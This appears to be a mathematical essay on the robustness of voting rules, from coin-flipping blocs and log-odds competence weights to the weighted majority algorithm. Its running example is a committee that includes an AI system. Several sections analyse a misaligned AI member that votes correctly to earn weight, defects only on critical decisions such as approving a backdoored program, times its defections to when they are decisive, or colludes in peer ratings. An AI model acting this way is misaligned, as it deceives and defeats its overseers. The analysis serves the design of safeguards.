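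Ehud Friedgut conjectured in 2004 that a bloc whose share of the group shrinks toward zero as the group grows can always force at least one of the two results, however long the messages are. Filmus and colleagues proved this for one-bit votes, even when 0 and 1 are not equally likely, with a bloc of about n(log log n)/log n in a group of n members. In September 2026, Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani announced a proof of the full conjecture, with a bloc of about n/√(log n).

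Their proof first replaces the rule with one that is no easier to control and in which raising a message never turns a 1 into a 0. It then looks for a member who can noticeably raise the chance of a 0, sets that member's message to the lowest value, and repeats. If a 0 becomes almost certain, the members chosen so far form the bloc. If no such member can be found before that happens, the remaining members have little combined influence towards 0. A theorem by Hamed Hatami then shows that a different bloc, of at most √n members, can force a 1. Other mathematicians have had little time to check the proof. If it is correct, then in a large group, some bloc with a small share of the members can control a one-round coin flip, however long the messages are.

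According to Filmus and colleagues, known procedures with several rounds withstand blocs of any fixed share below one half. In each round, a bloc can still wait for the honest messages before sending its own, but it has to send them before it sees the honest messages of later rounds. If members may send long messages, the number of rounds grows so slowly with group size that it is practically constant. With one-bit messages, these procedures take about log n rounds for n members.

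### Why these rules suit coin flips better than factual questions

A good coin-flipping rule makes both results about equally likely and hard to influence. On a factual question, the result should depend strongly on which way the votes lean, because the lean is evidence. Ivanov and Viola extend Ajtai and Linial's construction to independent votes that each come out as 1 with some known probability other than one half. This is useful for flipping a coin, but if 60% of members vote for an option because it is correct, a rule adjusted to make both results equally likely discards what the members know.

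A rule that resists blocs well when honest members vote by coin toss can also resist them poorly when honest members are informed. Suppose the honest members in the same group of 6,561 have competence 0.6. Under recursive majority, only 2⁸ = 256 adversaries, or 3.9% of the group, make the group wrong every time if they hold two of the three places at every level. Under simple majority, 256 adversaries would hardly matter, because the correct answer would still lead by about 1,000 votes on average. Simple majority's threshold of 17% allows almost 1,100 adversaries in a group of this size.

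The rules based on tribes have a similar weakness. One adversary in each tribe of a single division can stop that division from passing, so the group always answers 0 even if every honest member knows that the answer is 1. Tribes have roughly log n members, so the share of adversaries needed is about 1/log n, which falls towards zero as the group grows, whereas simple majority's 17% does not depend on the group's size.

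A bloc can exploit these weaknesses only if it controls the right members. If the group assigned places at random after the bloc had formed, 256 adversaries would be very unlikely to get the positions they needed in a recursive majority. But in a standing committee with a fixed structure, an attacker has time to choose whom to corrupt.

### An adversary who can change any votes

So far the bloc has consisted of particular members. An adversary who tampers with ballots or intercepts messages might instead see all the votes and then change any k of them. Simple majority is the best balanced rule against this adversary. A rule is balanced if each option wins for exactly half of the possible combinations of votes. *Designing Stable Elections* credits the argument to the mathematician Daniel Kane.

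Each combination of n votes corresponds to a corner of an n-dimensional cube, with an edge between two corners if they differ in one vote. A rule divides the corners into those where A wins and those where B wins. An adversary who can change one vote can change the winner at exactly the corners that have a neighbour where the other option wins, so the best rule has the fewest such corners.

Harper's inequality implies that no balanced rule has a smaller border than simple majority. The theorem concerns the set of all corners where A has at least some given number of votes. No other set of the same size has fewer corners within one step of it. The corners where A wins under simple majority form a set of this kind, and so do the corners where B wins. Every balanced rule splits the corners equally between A and B, so each of its sides is the same size as the matching side under simple majority,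 and the inequality applies to both.

The same reasoning covers larger k. Adding every corner within one step of simple majority's winning set gives a set of the same kind, in which A needs one fewer vote. For any other balanced rule, the enlarged set is at least as big as this one, and Harper's inequality applies again at each step.

The group of five with competences 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 can vote in 32 ways. Under simple majority, an adversary who can change one vote of its choice can alter the result in 20 of them. With weights of 1/3 for each strong member and 1/9 for each weaker one, which gave the highest accuracy when everyone was honest, the adversary can alter the result in 24. Under the expert rule, it can do so in all 32.

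The other rules discussed earlier resist larger blocs than simple majority does only when the bloc is fixed before the honest members vote. Under Ajtai and Linial's rule, an adversary who sees every vote can usually find a tribe that is one vote short of unanimity, or a division with only one unanimous tribe. Changing one well-chosen vote is then often enough to change the outcome.

Kane's result gives every combination of votes equal weight when counting the situations in which the adversary can succeed, so it applies to evenly split votes, not informed ones. Among rules that favour one option, a version of simple majority that requires a larger lead for the other option is best in the same sense. It is unclear whether anything similar holds for three or more options.

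### Random errors

Accidental errors, such as misread ballots or corrupted messages, affect the lead much less than deliberate changes to the same number of votes. Suppose each of about 10,000 votes has a 1% chance of flipping. About 100 votes flip, and each flip moves the lead by two. Some flips help A and others help B, so they partly cancel and typically move the lead by a total of about 20 votes. An adversary who changes 100 votes in the same direction moves it by 200.

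Peres, in *Noise Stability of Weighted Majority*, gives the exact limit for simple majority. If honest votes are like fair coins and each flips with probability ε, the chance that the result changes in a large group is

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos(1-2\varepsilon)$$

The leads before and after the errors both follow a normal distribution, with correlation 1−2ε. They behave like the positions of one random point in a plane, measured along two directions separated by an angle α, where cos α = 1−2ε. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre, so the two leads have opposite signs with probability α/π. At a flip rate of 1%, this probability is 6.4%.

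If one member alone decides the outcome, the result changes only when that member's vote flips, which happens 1% of the time. The earlier result that simple majority is the most stable rule therefore doesn't cover rules that give one member a large influence.

No weighted rule can be very unstable. Benjamini and colleagues proved that, at a flip rate of ε, the chance of a changed result is at most a constant times ε^(1/4), whatever the weights and group size, and asked how far the exponent could be improved. Peres proved a bound of 2√ε, which is 20% at a flip rate of 1%. A sharper version of his bound gives about 8% at the same rate in very large groups, not far above simple majority's 6.4%.

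The bound does not cover multilayer rules, in which groups vote separately and another vote combines their results. The United States Electoral College works roughly this way, and *Designing Stable Elections* reports that random errors are more than four times as likely to change its outcome as to change the outcome of a simple majority vote.

Spreading weight unequally does not always improve stability either. Benjamini and colleagues had conjectured that simple majority is the least stable weighted rule for any odd number of voters. Jain (2017), in *A Counterexample to the "Majority is Least Stable" Conjecture*, disproved this with five voters with weights of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. These weights always give the same result as the weights of 1/3 and 1/9 in the group of five. The weighted rule is less stable than simple majority only if the flip rate is above about 28%, and then by at most about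 0.13 percentage points. At a flip rate of 1%, the weighted rule is slightly more stable, with a 1.7% chance of a changed result compared with 1.8% for simple majority. A counterexample with five voters also leaves open Peres's question of whether simple majority is the least stable weighted rule in large groups with rare errors.

The next table compares random and deliberate vote changes in a group of 10,001 members whose votes are like fair coin flips. Each figure is the chance that random changes alter the result, or that an adversary can alter it deliberately.

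| Rule | Each vote flips with probability 1% | Adversary changes its choice of one vote | Adversary changes its choice of 100 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 6.4% | 1.6% | 95% |
| One member has weight 100, the rest weight 1 | 4.5% | 68% | over 99% |
| One decisive member | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Concentrating weight protects a group from random errors because most errors then fall on votes that barely affect the outcome, but it also gives an attacker an obvious target. In this example, replacing simple majority with a single decisive member reduces the chance that random errors change the outcome from 6.4% to 1%. However, an attacker who needed to change about 100 votes for a 95% chance of success now needs to control only that member.

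## Weighting votes by competence and the damage one heavy member can do

Groups usually concentrate voting weight in a few members to gain accuracy, not to guard against misread ballots. Log-odds weights make the best use of honest votes, but in a small committee they can give one very competent member complete control of the outcome.

### Deriving the log-odds weights

Under Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds on option A by a ratio: how likely the evidence would be if A were correct, divided by how likely it would be if B were correct. A member of competence p votes for A with probability p if A is correct and 1−p if B is correct. A vote for A therefore multiplies the odds on A by p/(1−p), and a vote for B divides them by the same number. If the votes are independent and the two options start out equally likely, A is the more probable answer when

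$$\prod_{i \text{ votes A}} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \;>\; \prod_{i \text{ votes B}} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. Each vote then counts for

$$w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

and the option with more total weight wins.

Suppose a member of competence 0.9 votes for A and three members of competence 0.6 vote for B. The single vote for A multiplies the odds on A by 9, and the three votes for B divide them by 1.5³, or about 3.4, so A is correct with probability 73%. With six members of competence 0.6 voting for B, the divisor would be 11.4, and B would be the better choice.

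No voting rule is right more often than log-odds weighting when the premises hold. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2018) gives a short proof. Every pattern of right and wrong votes has a mirror image in which right and wrong are swapped for every member. The group sees only who agreed with whom, so it cannot tell the two apart. It can be right in only one of the two cases, and log-odds weighting always makes it right in the likelier one.

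Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984) found this result independently. Shapley and Grofman later learned that engineers had already worked out the mathematics for pattern recognition and for building reliable digital systems from redundant parts. In machine learning, the same rule is called naive Bayes.

A member's log-odds weight depends only on its own competence, so the weight stays the same when others join or leave, but the member's influence changes. Shapley and Grofman point out that the same member can be a dictator in one group and have no effect on the outcome in another.

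| Competence | Log-odds weight | Weight in votes of a 0.6 member | Unanimous 0.6 members it outweighs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 5.4 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 11.3 | 11 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 17.0 | 17 |

A member's weight has no upper limit as its competence approaches 1, but it grows slowly. Once a member is rarely wrong, each tenfold cut in its error rate adds about 5.7 times the weight of a member with competence 0.6. A member that errs once in a million questions has only 34 times the weight of the 0.6 member.

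### When the best rule is simple majority or the expert rule

Different weights often produce the same rule, because a rule depends only on which sets of members can win. If one member's log-odds weight exceeds the total of all the others, the expert rule, which follows that member alone, is best. Simple majority is best when the weakest majority outweighs the strongest minority.

Ben-Yashar and Nitzan note in *Are Two Better than One?* that in a group of three, simple majority beats the expert rule if any two weights add up to more than the third. An example from Shapley and Grofman shows how abruptly the best rule can change. With competences of 0.55, 0.6 and 0.7, the strongest member's weight of 0.85 exceeds the other two combined (0.61), so the group should follow that member and be right 70% of the time, compared with 67.3% under simple majority. If the weakest member improves from 0.55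 to 0.65, the two smaller weights add up to 1.02, so simple majority becomes the best rule and is right 71.9% of the time.

Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025), in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, give an example of a five-member group with competences of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. Under log-odds weights, the strongest member decides every vote, so the group is right 90% of the time, compared with 82% under simple majority.

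How often either extreme is best depends on how competence varies. *Expert Rule Versus Majority Rule Under Partial Information, II* (Berend and Sapir, 2002) studied groups whose members' competences are drawn at random between 0.5 and 1. Earlier simulations of five-member groups, with every value in that range equally likely, found the expert rule best about 20% of the time and simple majority about 2% of the time. The rule that was most often best, at 23%, gave the strongest member two votes, the next three one vote each, and the weakest none. In groups of fifteen, neither extreme was best in a noticeable share of cases.

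Berend and Sapir warn that the 20% and 2% do not measure how accurate the two rules are. Simple majority counts as best in a group of eleven only if the six weakest members should prevail when the five strongest all disagree with them. A rule can produce the wrong decision in that rare situation and still perform well overall. *One person, one weight* (Baharad, Nitzan and Segal-Halevi, 2022) addresses the concern that competence weights give a skilled minority too much power. Abramowitz and colleagues cite it for the finding that simple majority comes close to the best possible accuracy for some distributions of competence above one half.

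Weighting votes by competence therefore helps most when one member is far more competent than the rest, which is also when it gives the most weight to a single member.

### Members who are usually wrong

A member with competence below one half gets a negative log-odds weight, which, as Romaniega Sancho notes, amounts to reversing its vote. A member that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, because the group can do the opposite of what it votes for. Abramowitz and colleagues use the term "anti-dictator" for a member whose reversed vote decides the outcome, and they mention spacecraft sensors that have drifted so far that their readings are reliably wrong.

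If the example committee knew that its AI system was wrong 99% of the time, it could reverse the system's vote and be right 99% of the time. More generally, if a group knew how accurate each member was on the question at hand, and the votes were independent, adding a member could never make the group less accurate, because the group could give that member a weight of zero. An adversary can do harm only by voting correctly often enough to earn a positive weight and then voting wrongly on a question where the group still trusts it.

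Reversing votes is also risky against an adversary that adapts. Shapley and Grofman imagine three voters, one of whom an opponent has bribed or deceived into voting wrong, though nobody knows which. The other two are each right with probability r. If all three agree, they must all be wrong, so the group does best by following any two-to-one majority but rejecting a unanimous verdict. With r = 0.9, this rule is right 82% of the time, compared with 81% for simple majority.

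Now suppose the opponent controls the bribed vote and knows both the rule and the other two votes. When the honest voters agree, the opponent can vote with them to have their choice rejected or against them to have it accepted. When they disagree, its vote decides the majority. The opponent therefore has complete control under the rule that gained one percentage point against a predictable adversary. Under simple majority, the group would still be right 81% of the time.

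### The example committee with an honest or adversarial system

The AI system's competence of 0.99 gives it a weight of 11.3 votes, and the ten members of competence 0.6 have ten votes between them. The system always decides the outcome, so the weighted rule gives the same results as the expert rule.

| AI system | Log-odds weights | Simple majority |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 99% | 83.2% |
| Partisan, average over both options | 50% | 73.3% |
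| Adversarial, always wrong | 0% | 63.3% |

Weighting gains 15.8 percentage points if the system is honest and loses 63.3 if it is adversarial. If m is the probability that it is adversarial, the two rules are equally accurate when

$$0.158\,(1-m) = 0.633\,m$$

which gives m ≈ 20%. Both rules are then right about 79% of the time. If the danger is that the system is a partisan, the break-even probability is about 40%, but on questions where the partisan's favourite is wrong, the weighted committee is never right.

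The 20% can describe two situations. If the system votes wrongly on a random fifth of decisions, the weighted committee's mistakes are spread throughout its work. If there is a 20% chance that the system is adversarial on every decision, the average error rate is the same, but the committee could end up always being wrong. A group that could not survive that should accept much less than a 20% risk of it.

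A member does not have to be decisive to do this kind of damage. With equal votes, an honest member adds 2p−1 votes on average to the correct option's lead, so a member with weight w adds w(2p−1). Berend and Kontorovich prove that the optimal rule's error probability is small exactly when the sum of these averages, the expected margin, is large. Bad members who always vote wrongly subtract their full weight, so the expected margin turns against the truth when

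$$W_{\text{bad}} > \sum_{\text{honest}} w_i\,(2p_i-1)$$

Ten members of competence 0.6 give the correct answer an expected lead of two votes. An adversary whose weight exceeds two votes makes the expected margin favor the wrong answer, and being credited with a competence of about 0.69 is enough to get that weight. If the adversary's weight is exactly two votes and a coin toss settles ties, the committee is right about 51% of the time. This falls to 38.2% if the weight is slightly higher.

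Modest extra weight can risk a large loss of accuracy for a very small gain. Suppose the committee rates its eleventh member's competence at 0.7 and gives it the corresponding 2.1 votes. If that member is honest, accuracy rises from 77.4% under simple majority to 77.6%. If it is an adversary that always votes wrongly, accuracy falls from 63.3% to 38.2%. The extra weight is worth giving only if the chance that the member is an adversary is below about 1%. Weighting could raise accuracy much more in the original committee, so that committee could accept a much larger risk.

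### How unequal weights reduce the number of members an attacker needs

To control every outcome however the honest members vote, an attacker has to capture members holding more than half the total weight. In a group of eleven with equal competence, that takes six members. If ten have competence 0.6 and one has 0.9, it takes four: the strong member and three others. With two members of 0.9 and nine of 0.6, capturing the two strong members is enough. In the example committee, the attacker needs to capture only the AI system.

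A second strong member partly protects a committee when the other is captured. Suppose the committee has two AI systems of competence 0.99 and nine members of competence 0.6. If both systems are honest, the weighted rule is right 99.5% of the time. If one is adversarial, the two usually cancel and the nine other members decide, so the committee is right 72.6% of the time. With only one system, and that one adversarial, it would never be right. The protection works only if the two systems do not fail together, and an attacker who can corrupt one copy of a model could probably corrupt another in the same way.

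In large groups, a single member poses little danger because log-odds weights grow slowly. To outweigh a thousand unanimous members of competence 0.6, a member would need an error rate of about one in 10¹⁷⁶. But a small number of heavy members can be dangerous. The thousand members have an expected lead of 200 votes, so 18 adversarial systems with 11.3 votes each have a slightly better than even chance of making the group wrong, and 24 succeed about 99% of the time. With equal votes, 200 adversaries would be needed for an even chance. Weighting by competence therefore reduces the share of adversaries the group can tolerate from about 17% to less than 2%.

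Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025), in *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, call a voting rule "robust" if, whatever the probabilities of different preferences, at least one voter gets their preferred outcome more than half the time. This standard applies to voters with differing preferences and no correct answer, and it does not measure robustness to adversaries. If nothing is known about those probabilities, the robust rules are exactly the weighted majority rules that never produce ties. A rule with a decisive member meets the standard because that member always gets their preferred outcome.

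### The premises of the optimality theorem

Berend and Kontorovich list two assumptions, independent votes and equal prior odds. They consider only independence truly restrictive, because a group can estimate the prior odds from data. Nitzan and Paroush, in *The significance of independent decisions*, say that analysing every form of dependence may be "hopelessly complex". Shapley and Grofman suggest a practical approximation, which is to sort members into blocs whose votes are related, find the best rule within each bloc, and then give each bloc a log-odds weight as if it were one member. Ten people who all repeat the same source would then count as one person.

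Dependence can also make a different kind of rule better than any set of weights. Shapley and Grofman put nine voters into three districts. In each district, one unidentified voter is always wrong, and the other two are right 90% of the time. A simple majority of all nine is right 88.6% of the time, but a majority of the three district majorities is right 90.5% of the time, because each district has only one bad voter. Like recursive majority, this rule is vulnerable to well-placed bad voters, since four of them could control two districts.

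Abramowitz and colleagues call exact knowledge of competence "highly unrealistic", so groups have to estimate it. If everyone is honest, fairly large mistakes can do little harm. Misjudging a member's odds of being right by some factor changes its weight only by the logarithm of that factor, and small changes in weights often don't affect which sets of members can win a vote. For five members who are all better than chance, there are only seven distinct weighted rules.

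In the example committee, an AI system credited with competence above 0.983 has enough weight to decide every vote alone. If the system is honest and its true competence is 0.95, but the committee credits it with 0.99, the committee is right 95.0% of the time, and correct weights would raise that only to 95.1%. But if the committee mistakes an adversarial system for an honest one, the system can make every decision wrong.

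Weighting a member by its overall record assumes that it is equally competent on every question. But a system with a 99% record might always be right on nine-tenths of questions and be right 90% of the time on the rest. Its proper weight on those harder questions is 5.4 votes, not 11.3. Using the larger weight does little harm here too, lowering the committee's accuracy on the hard questions from 90.6% to 90.0%. The loss is small because the system's errors are still honest. An adversary can do much more damage by concentrating its errors on particular questions.

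The theorem's log-odds weights maximise how often the group is right, which treats all mistakes as equally bad. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* (1984) also covers biased rules, in which one option needs more than half the weight to win. A group that wants to minimise expected loss can keep the log-odds weights and require a larger lead for the riskier option.

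Suppose the example committee is deciding whether to approve a program, and approving one with a hidden backdoor is a hundred times as bad as rejecting a safe one. The committee should then approve the program only if the odds that it is safe exceed 100 to 1. If the program is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the vote, the AI system's vote to approve brings the odds to 99 to 1, so approval also needs at least six of the other ten votes.

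With a higher required lead, an adversarial system can get a program with a backdoor approved only when six or more of the others wrongly favour approval, which happens 16.6% of the time. This protects the committee against the worse mistake, but the system can still block every safe program.

Like standard jury models, the theorem assumes that every member wants the correct option to win. Nitzan and Paroush describe members with "identical objectives" but different abilities, such as the heads of production, marketing and personnel who run a firm together. A misaligned member violates this assumption, and its past accuracy may give no sign of it.

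### Including misalignment in competence

A defender of competence weights can reply that the theorem still holds and that the mistake was in the competence estimate, which should reflect all of a member's wrong votes, whether they come from malice or ignorance. If an AI system has a 1% chance of being adversarial, its competence falls from 0.99 to 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. Its weight then falls from 11.3 votes to 9.6, and it is no longer decisive.

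This reply is correct but incomplete. Even a small chance of misalignment quickly reduces the voting weight of a system that is otherwise almost never wrong, because that chance soon becomes its main source of error.

| Chance that the system is adversarial | Weight in votes | Accuracy if it is honest | Accuracy if it is adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.3 | 99.0% | 0% |
| 1% | 9.6 | 99.0% | 0.6% |
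| 5% | 6.8 | 98.9% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 5.2 | 98.0% | 16.7% |
| 20% | 3.3 | 94.0% | 38.2% |
| 40% | 0.9 | 83.2% | 63.3% |

At a 20% risk, discounting makes the committee right 82.8% of the time on average, while simple majority and the undiscounted weights are both right about 79% of the time. The break-even probability is therefore not a point at which the committee should switch from one rule to the other. Intermediate weights are better than either. (If the risk rises to about 49.5%, the vote carries no information, and beyond that the best rule reverses it.)

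The discount can also depend on which way the system votes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI system is a partisan that always declares programs safe. A verdict of "safe" should then count for only 5.4 votes, since a partisan would give it regardless of the evidence. A verdict of "unsafe" should still count for the full 11.3, because a partisan would never give it. The committee can apply this discount only if it knows which outcome a misaligned system would favor.

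Even a correct discount offers little protection when the risk is small. At a 1% risk, the system can no longer decide every vote alone, but if it is adversarial, the committee is still wrong unless all ten other members are right, which happens 0.6% of the time. At a 5% risk, an adversarial system still makes the committee wrong more than 95% of the time. Protection is weak because the discounted weights maximise average accuracy, which an unlikely failure hardly affects. A group that wants some protection against an adversarial system has to give up some average accuracy, for example by capping weights.

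### Members that defect only on the most important decisions

The reply has a more serious problem if a misaligned member behaves well until a decision matters to it. Suppose one decision in a thousand is critical, and the AI system is right on 99% of the others but always votes wrongly on the critical one. Its average competence is 0.989, which gives it a weight of 11.1 votes, so it is still decisive. Its defections are so rare that they barely reduce its weight.

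If a wrong critical decision does as much harm as a thousand wrong ordinary ones, the weighted committee does almost twice as much harm as simple majority, even though it makes the correct decision more often (98.9% against 83.2%). Over a thousand decisions, one of them critical, the weighted committee can expect about ten ordinary mistakes and one critical mistake, which together do as much harm as 1,010 ordinary mistakes. Simple majority makes about 168 ordinary mistakes but gets the critical decision wrong only 36.7% of the time, so its expected harm equals that of 535 ordinary mistakes. In this example, simple majority does less harm whenever a critical mistake is more than about 250 times as harmful as an ordinary one.

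A defender of the theorem can answer that the committee should weight the system by its competence on the question at hand, not by its average over all questions. If the committee recognises the critical decision in advance, it can keep the system's full weight for ordinary decisions and use equal votes for the critical one. The expected loss then falls to 377, lower than under either rule alone. If the system is honest, the change lowers the committee's accuracy by about 16 percentage points on one decision in a thousand.

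This answer is correct in principle. High stakes alone do not justify equal votes, because equal votes beat full weight on the critical decision only if the chance of defection there is above 20%. But the committee cannot learn that chance from past votes on ordinary decisions, because an honest system and one that defects only on critical decisions produce the same record on them. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely under two hypotheses leaves the odds between them unchanged. Ten thousand correct routine votes can establish how skilled the system is, but a committee that began with a 5% suspicion that the system would defect on a critical question should still have a 5% suspicion afterwards. It would need evidence other than routine votes to improve that estimate.

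The committee also has to identify the critical decisions before the system does. A vote to approve a software update may look routine to the ten people but be the one in a thousand that matters for a misaligned system's goals. A system competent enough to earn a large weight may also be better than the other members at recognising such a vote.

Finally, a discount assumes a fixed chance of defection, but a misaligned member that can predict the other votes may defect only when doing so would make the wrong answer win. For an AI system with a weight of 3.3 votes, this requires at least four of the other ten members to be wrong. On the critical questions, such selective defection harms the committee as much as always voting wrongly would, but it leaves the system with a better record. It also makes the system's errors depend on the other members' votes, which violates the independence premise,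 and no single competence figure describes the system correctly.

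## Weights learned from past performance

Log-odds weights depend on each member's competence, which a group rarely knows. The group can estimate competence from past votes, ask members to rate one another, or start with equal weights and adjust them after every decision. Under any of these methods, a misaligned member can gain weight and misuse it later.

### Estimating competence from a record

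The obvious estimate of a member's competence is the share of past questions it answered correctly. A member that was right on k of m questions gets an estimated competence of k/m and a weight of ln(k/(m−k)). In *A Finite Sample Analysis of the Naive Bayes Classifier*, Berend and Kontorovich (2015) studied how well this works when members vote independently and their competence never changes. No rule based on such a record is best for every possible set of true competences, so the optimality theorem does not apply to these estimated weights.

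A weaker form of the guarantee for known competences holds when the weights are estimated from past performance. If each of n estimated weights is within ε of its true value, the errors can shift the correct option's margin by at most nε, so the guarantee weakens only slightly as long as nε is small compared with the expected margin. As the record lengthens, ε shrinks towards zero and the guarantee approaches its original strength.

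The number of past questions needed is proportional to 1/min(p, 1−p), because the estimate depends on seeing enough right answers or wrong answers, whichever are rarer. A member of competence 0.99 makes about one error in a hundred questions. Its weight is infinite if it makes no errors, 4.6 if it makes one, and 3.9 if it makes two.

By Berend and Kontorovich's formula, records of about 1,500 questions for each ordinary member of the example committee and 61,000 for the AI system are enough to estimate every weight to within 0.5 of its true value with 95% confidence. An error of 0.5 is about 1.2 times the weight of a member who is right 60% of the time. The formula is cautious, and a normal approximation for a single member gives about 70 questions for an ordinary member and 1,600 for the AI system. The AI system still needs a record more than twenty times as long.

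A group that doesn't know its members' true competences can't tell whether its record is long enough. Berend and Kontorovich therefore offer a test that uses only the record, and they give an upper limit on the probability that a group passes the test and then decides wrongly. To bring that limit to 5%, eleven members would each need a record of about 48,000 questions and a combined expected margin of almost 15. The example committee's margin is 5.3, so it would fail the test even with perfect estimates, although it is right 99% of the time when its members are honest.

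Short records produce extreme weights by luck. A member of competence 0.6 has an 8% chance of answering five questions out of five correctly, and among ten such members there is a 55% chance that at least one does. A member with a perfect record gets infinite weight and decides every vote unless another member's record is also perfect or entirely wrong.

One remedy is to weight each member by their estimated competence minus one half, so that no weight can exceed 0.5. This works even with a record of a single question. It can't take full advantage of one outstanding member, but the loss seems modest. Berend and Kontorovich conjecture that, when competences are known exactly, accuracy with these weights is never more than 1/16, or about six percentage points, below the best possible. A group with one perfect member and two whose competence is just above 0.75 comes close to that limit, because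 the two outvote the perfect member whenever both are wrong.

In the example committee, these weights would give the AI system 4.9 votes, which has the same effect as discounting its log-odds weight for a 10% risk that it is adversarial.

The Bayesian remedy starts from a prior belief about competence. If every competence from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the weight is

$$\ln\frac{k+1}{m-k+1}$$

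which amounts to adding one right and one wrong answer to each record. Five right answers out of five then earn a weight of 1.8 instead of infinity. Berend and Kontorovich prove that no rule based on the record does better on average if the prior is correct, but they could not compute how often this one errs.

They also compared the rules in simulations with five members. When one member had competence 0.9997 and the others ranged from about 0.50 to 0.77, the unadjusted log-odds estimates overtook the bounded weights after about 13 past questions per member. When they drew competences uniformly from 0 to 1, overtaking them took about 60 questions per member, and the Bayesian weights were best throughout.

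All these results treat competence as fixed. Under the Bayesian formula, an AI system needs 57 correct answers in a row to outweigh ten members known to have competence 0.6. A misaligned system that can answer 57 routine questions correctly can therefore take control of the committee.

### Members who judge one another

A group with no record of correct answers can ask for opinions about competence instead. Abramowitz and colleagues model judges who rate each voter by how often they expect to agree with that voter. A judge of competence p_j then rates a voter of competence p at

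$$p_j\,p+(1-p_j)(1-p)$$

The judge's mistakes pull every rating towards one half. In the group with competences of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, a judge of competence 0.6 gives the strongest voter a weight of 0.32, which the other four can together outvote. The group is still right 89.8% of the time, compared with 90% under the best weights. Getting the order of the weights roughly right matters more than getting their sizes right. But a judge of competence 0.4 gives every weight the wrong sign, and the group is right only 10.2% of the time.

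If several judges score the voters and the group averages the scores, the result can be exactly optimal even when no judge is accurate. This happens when the judges' errors cancel, so that the geometric mean of their estimated odds equals the true odds for each voter. Abramowitz and colleagues say it is unclear when to expect this. In their simulations, a second judge rarely helped, and a weak judge sometimes left the group worse off than having no judges at all.

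Dishonest judges are a bigger problem because log-odds scores have no upper limit, so a single judge can dominate the average by giving one voter an enormous score. Abramowitz and Mattei consider making each judge's scores add up to 1, as a kind of one-person-one-vote for judges (*Distributed Weighting of Experts*, 2022).

Suppose eleven members judge one another under this rule. Each of nine honest members divides its score equally among the other ten, while two colluding members give their full scores to each other. Their false judgements roughly double the pair's share of the weight, from 18% to 35%.

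In a more elaborate method, which Abramowitz and Mattei credit to Grofman and Feld, a member's weight is the sum of the scores it receives, each multiplied by the weight of the member who gave it. Google's PageRank ranks web pages in a similar way. With the same eleven members, the two accomplices end up with all the weight, because they receive some from everyone else and give none back. If the group divided 15% of the weight equally regardless of the scores, the pair would still hold about 62%. Honest members could prevent this only by giving the accomplices much lower scores, which requires knowing whom to distrust.

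### The weighted majority algorithm

When the correct answer becomes known after each vote, a group can adjust its weights without estimating competence at all. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, analysed a method that does this. The version that Charikar (2013), in *Learning from Experts*, teaches has four steps:

1. Give every member a weight of 1.
2. Add up the weight behind each option and follow the heavier side.
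3. When the correct answer becomes known, halve the weight of every member that voted wrongly.
4. Repeat with the next question.

Littlestone and Warmuth multiply the weight of a member who errs by a penalty factor, which can be any value below 1. Their basic version does this only when the group has also made a mistake, but their bounds still hold if members are penalized for every error. A factor of 0 removes a member's vote after a single penalty, so no votes remain once every member has been penalized.

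If the best of n members makes m mistakes, the number of mistakes M that the group makes under the halving version satisfies

$$M \le 2.41\,(m+\log_2 n)$$

The proof compares the total weight with the best member's weight. The total starts at n. Whenever the group errs, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, and halving that part removes at least a quarter of the total. After M group mistakes, the total is therefore at most n(3/4)^M. The best member alone still has a weight of (1/2)^m, and the total cannot be smaller than that, so

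$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^m \le n\left(\tfrac34\right)^M$$

Taking logarithms gives the bound, since 1/log₂(4/3) is about 2.41.

The proof holds however the other members vote, even if they know the right answers, coordinate, and react to everything that has happened so far. If one of eleven members is never wrong and the other ten are coordinated adversaries, the weighted vote makes at most eight mistakes however many decisions the group takes, while a simple majority would be wrong every time. *Robust Online Learning* (2026) uses a related guarantee because that guarantee covers members whose predictions adapt to an adversary.

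Choosing at random improves the worst case. If slightly more than half the weight is on the wrong side, the deterministic rule always errs, while a group that picks each option with probability proportional to its weight errs only about half the time. With halving, the expected number of mistakes is then at most 1.39m + 2 ln n. A milder penalty can bring the factor on m arbitrarily close to 1, but it makes the second term larger.

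The deterministic bound is useful only if some member is very good. If the best member errs on more than about 21% of questions, it doesn't guarantee that the group is right even half the time. The algorithm also handles equally competent honest members badly. Ten members of competence 0.6 are right 73.3% of the time with equal votes and ties settled by coin toss. When each error halves a member's weight, small differences in luck accumulate until one member outweighs all the others combined, and the group's accuracy falls towards 60%. Estimated log-odds weights avoid this problem because they become more equal as the record grows.

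### A member that earns trust and then defects

The bound limits how many mistakes the group makes, but not which ones. It also compares the group with the member who has the best record over the whole sequence, who may not be the member with the most weight now.

Suppose one member of a group of eleven is right for twenty rounds and wrong in every round after that, while each of the other ten errs 40% of the time. After round 20, the first member still has a weight of 1, and the others, with eight errors each, have a weight of 1/256 each. The first member therefore has about 26 times the weight of all the others combined when it starts voting wrongly.

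If one of eleven members starts voting wrong every round, each vote halves its weight. The others also lose weight when they err, so its weight relative to theirs falls by only about a third per round. If the others err at their average rates, it outweighs all ten combined for eight rounds, and the group decides wrongly each time. After that, it can still tip the result when the others are divided. If they keep splitting six to four in favour of the correct option, the group is wrong for about twelve rounds in total.

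Chance somewhat shortens the period of full control. An honest member that made only four errors in the first twenty rounds has sixteen times the weight of one that made eight, so the honest members' combined weight is usually larger than it would be if each had made the average number of errors. When calculated with expected weights, full control lasts for five decisions. Simple majority would have made about three mistakes in the first twenty rounds and about three more in the next eight.

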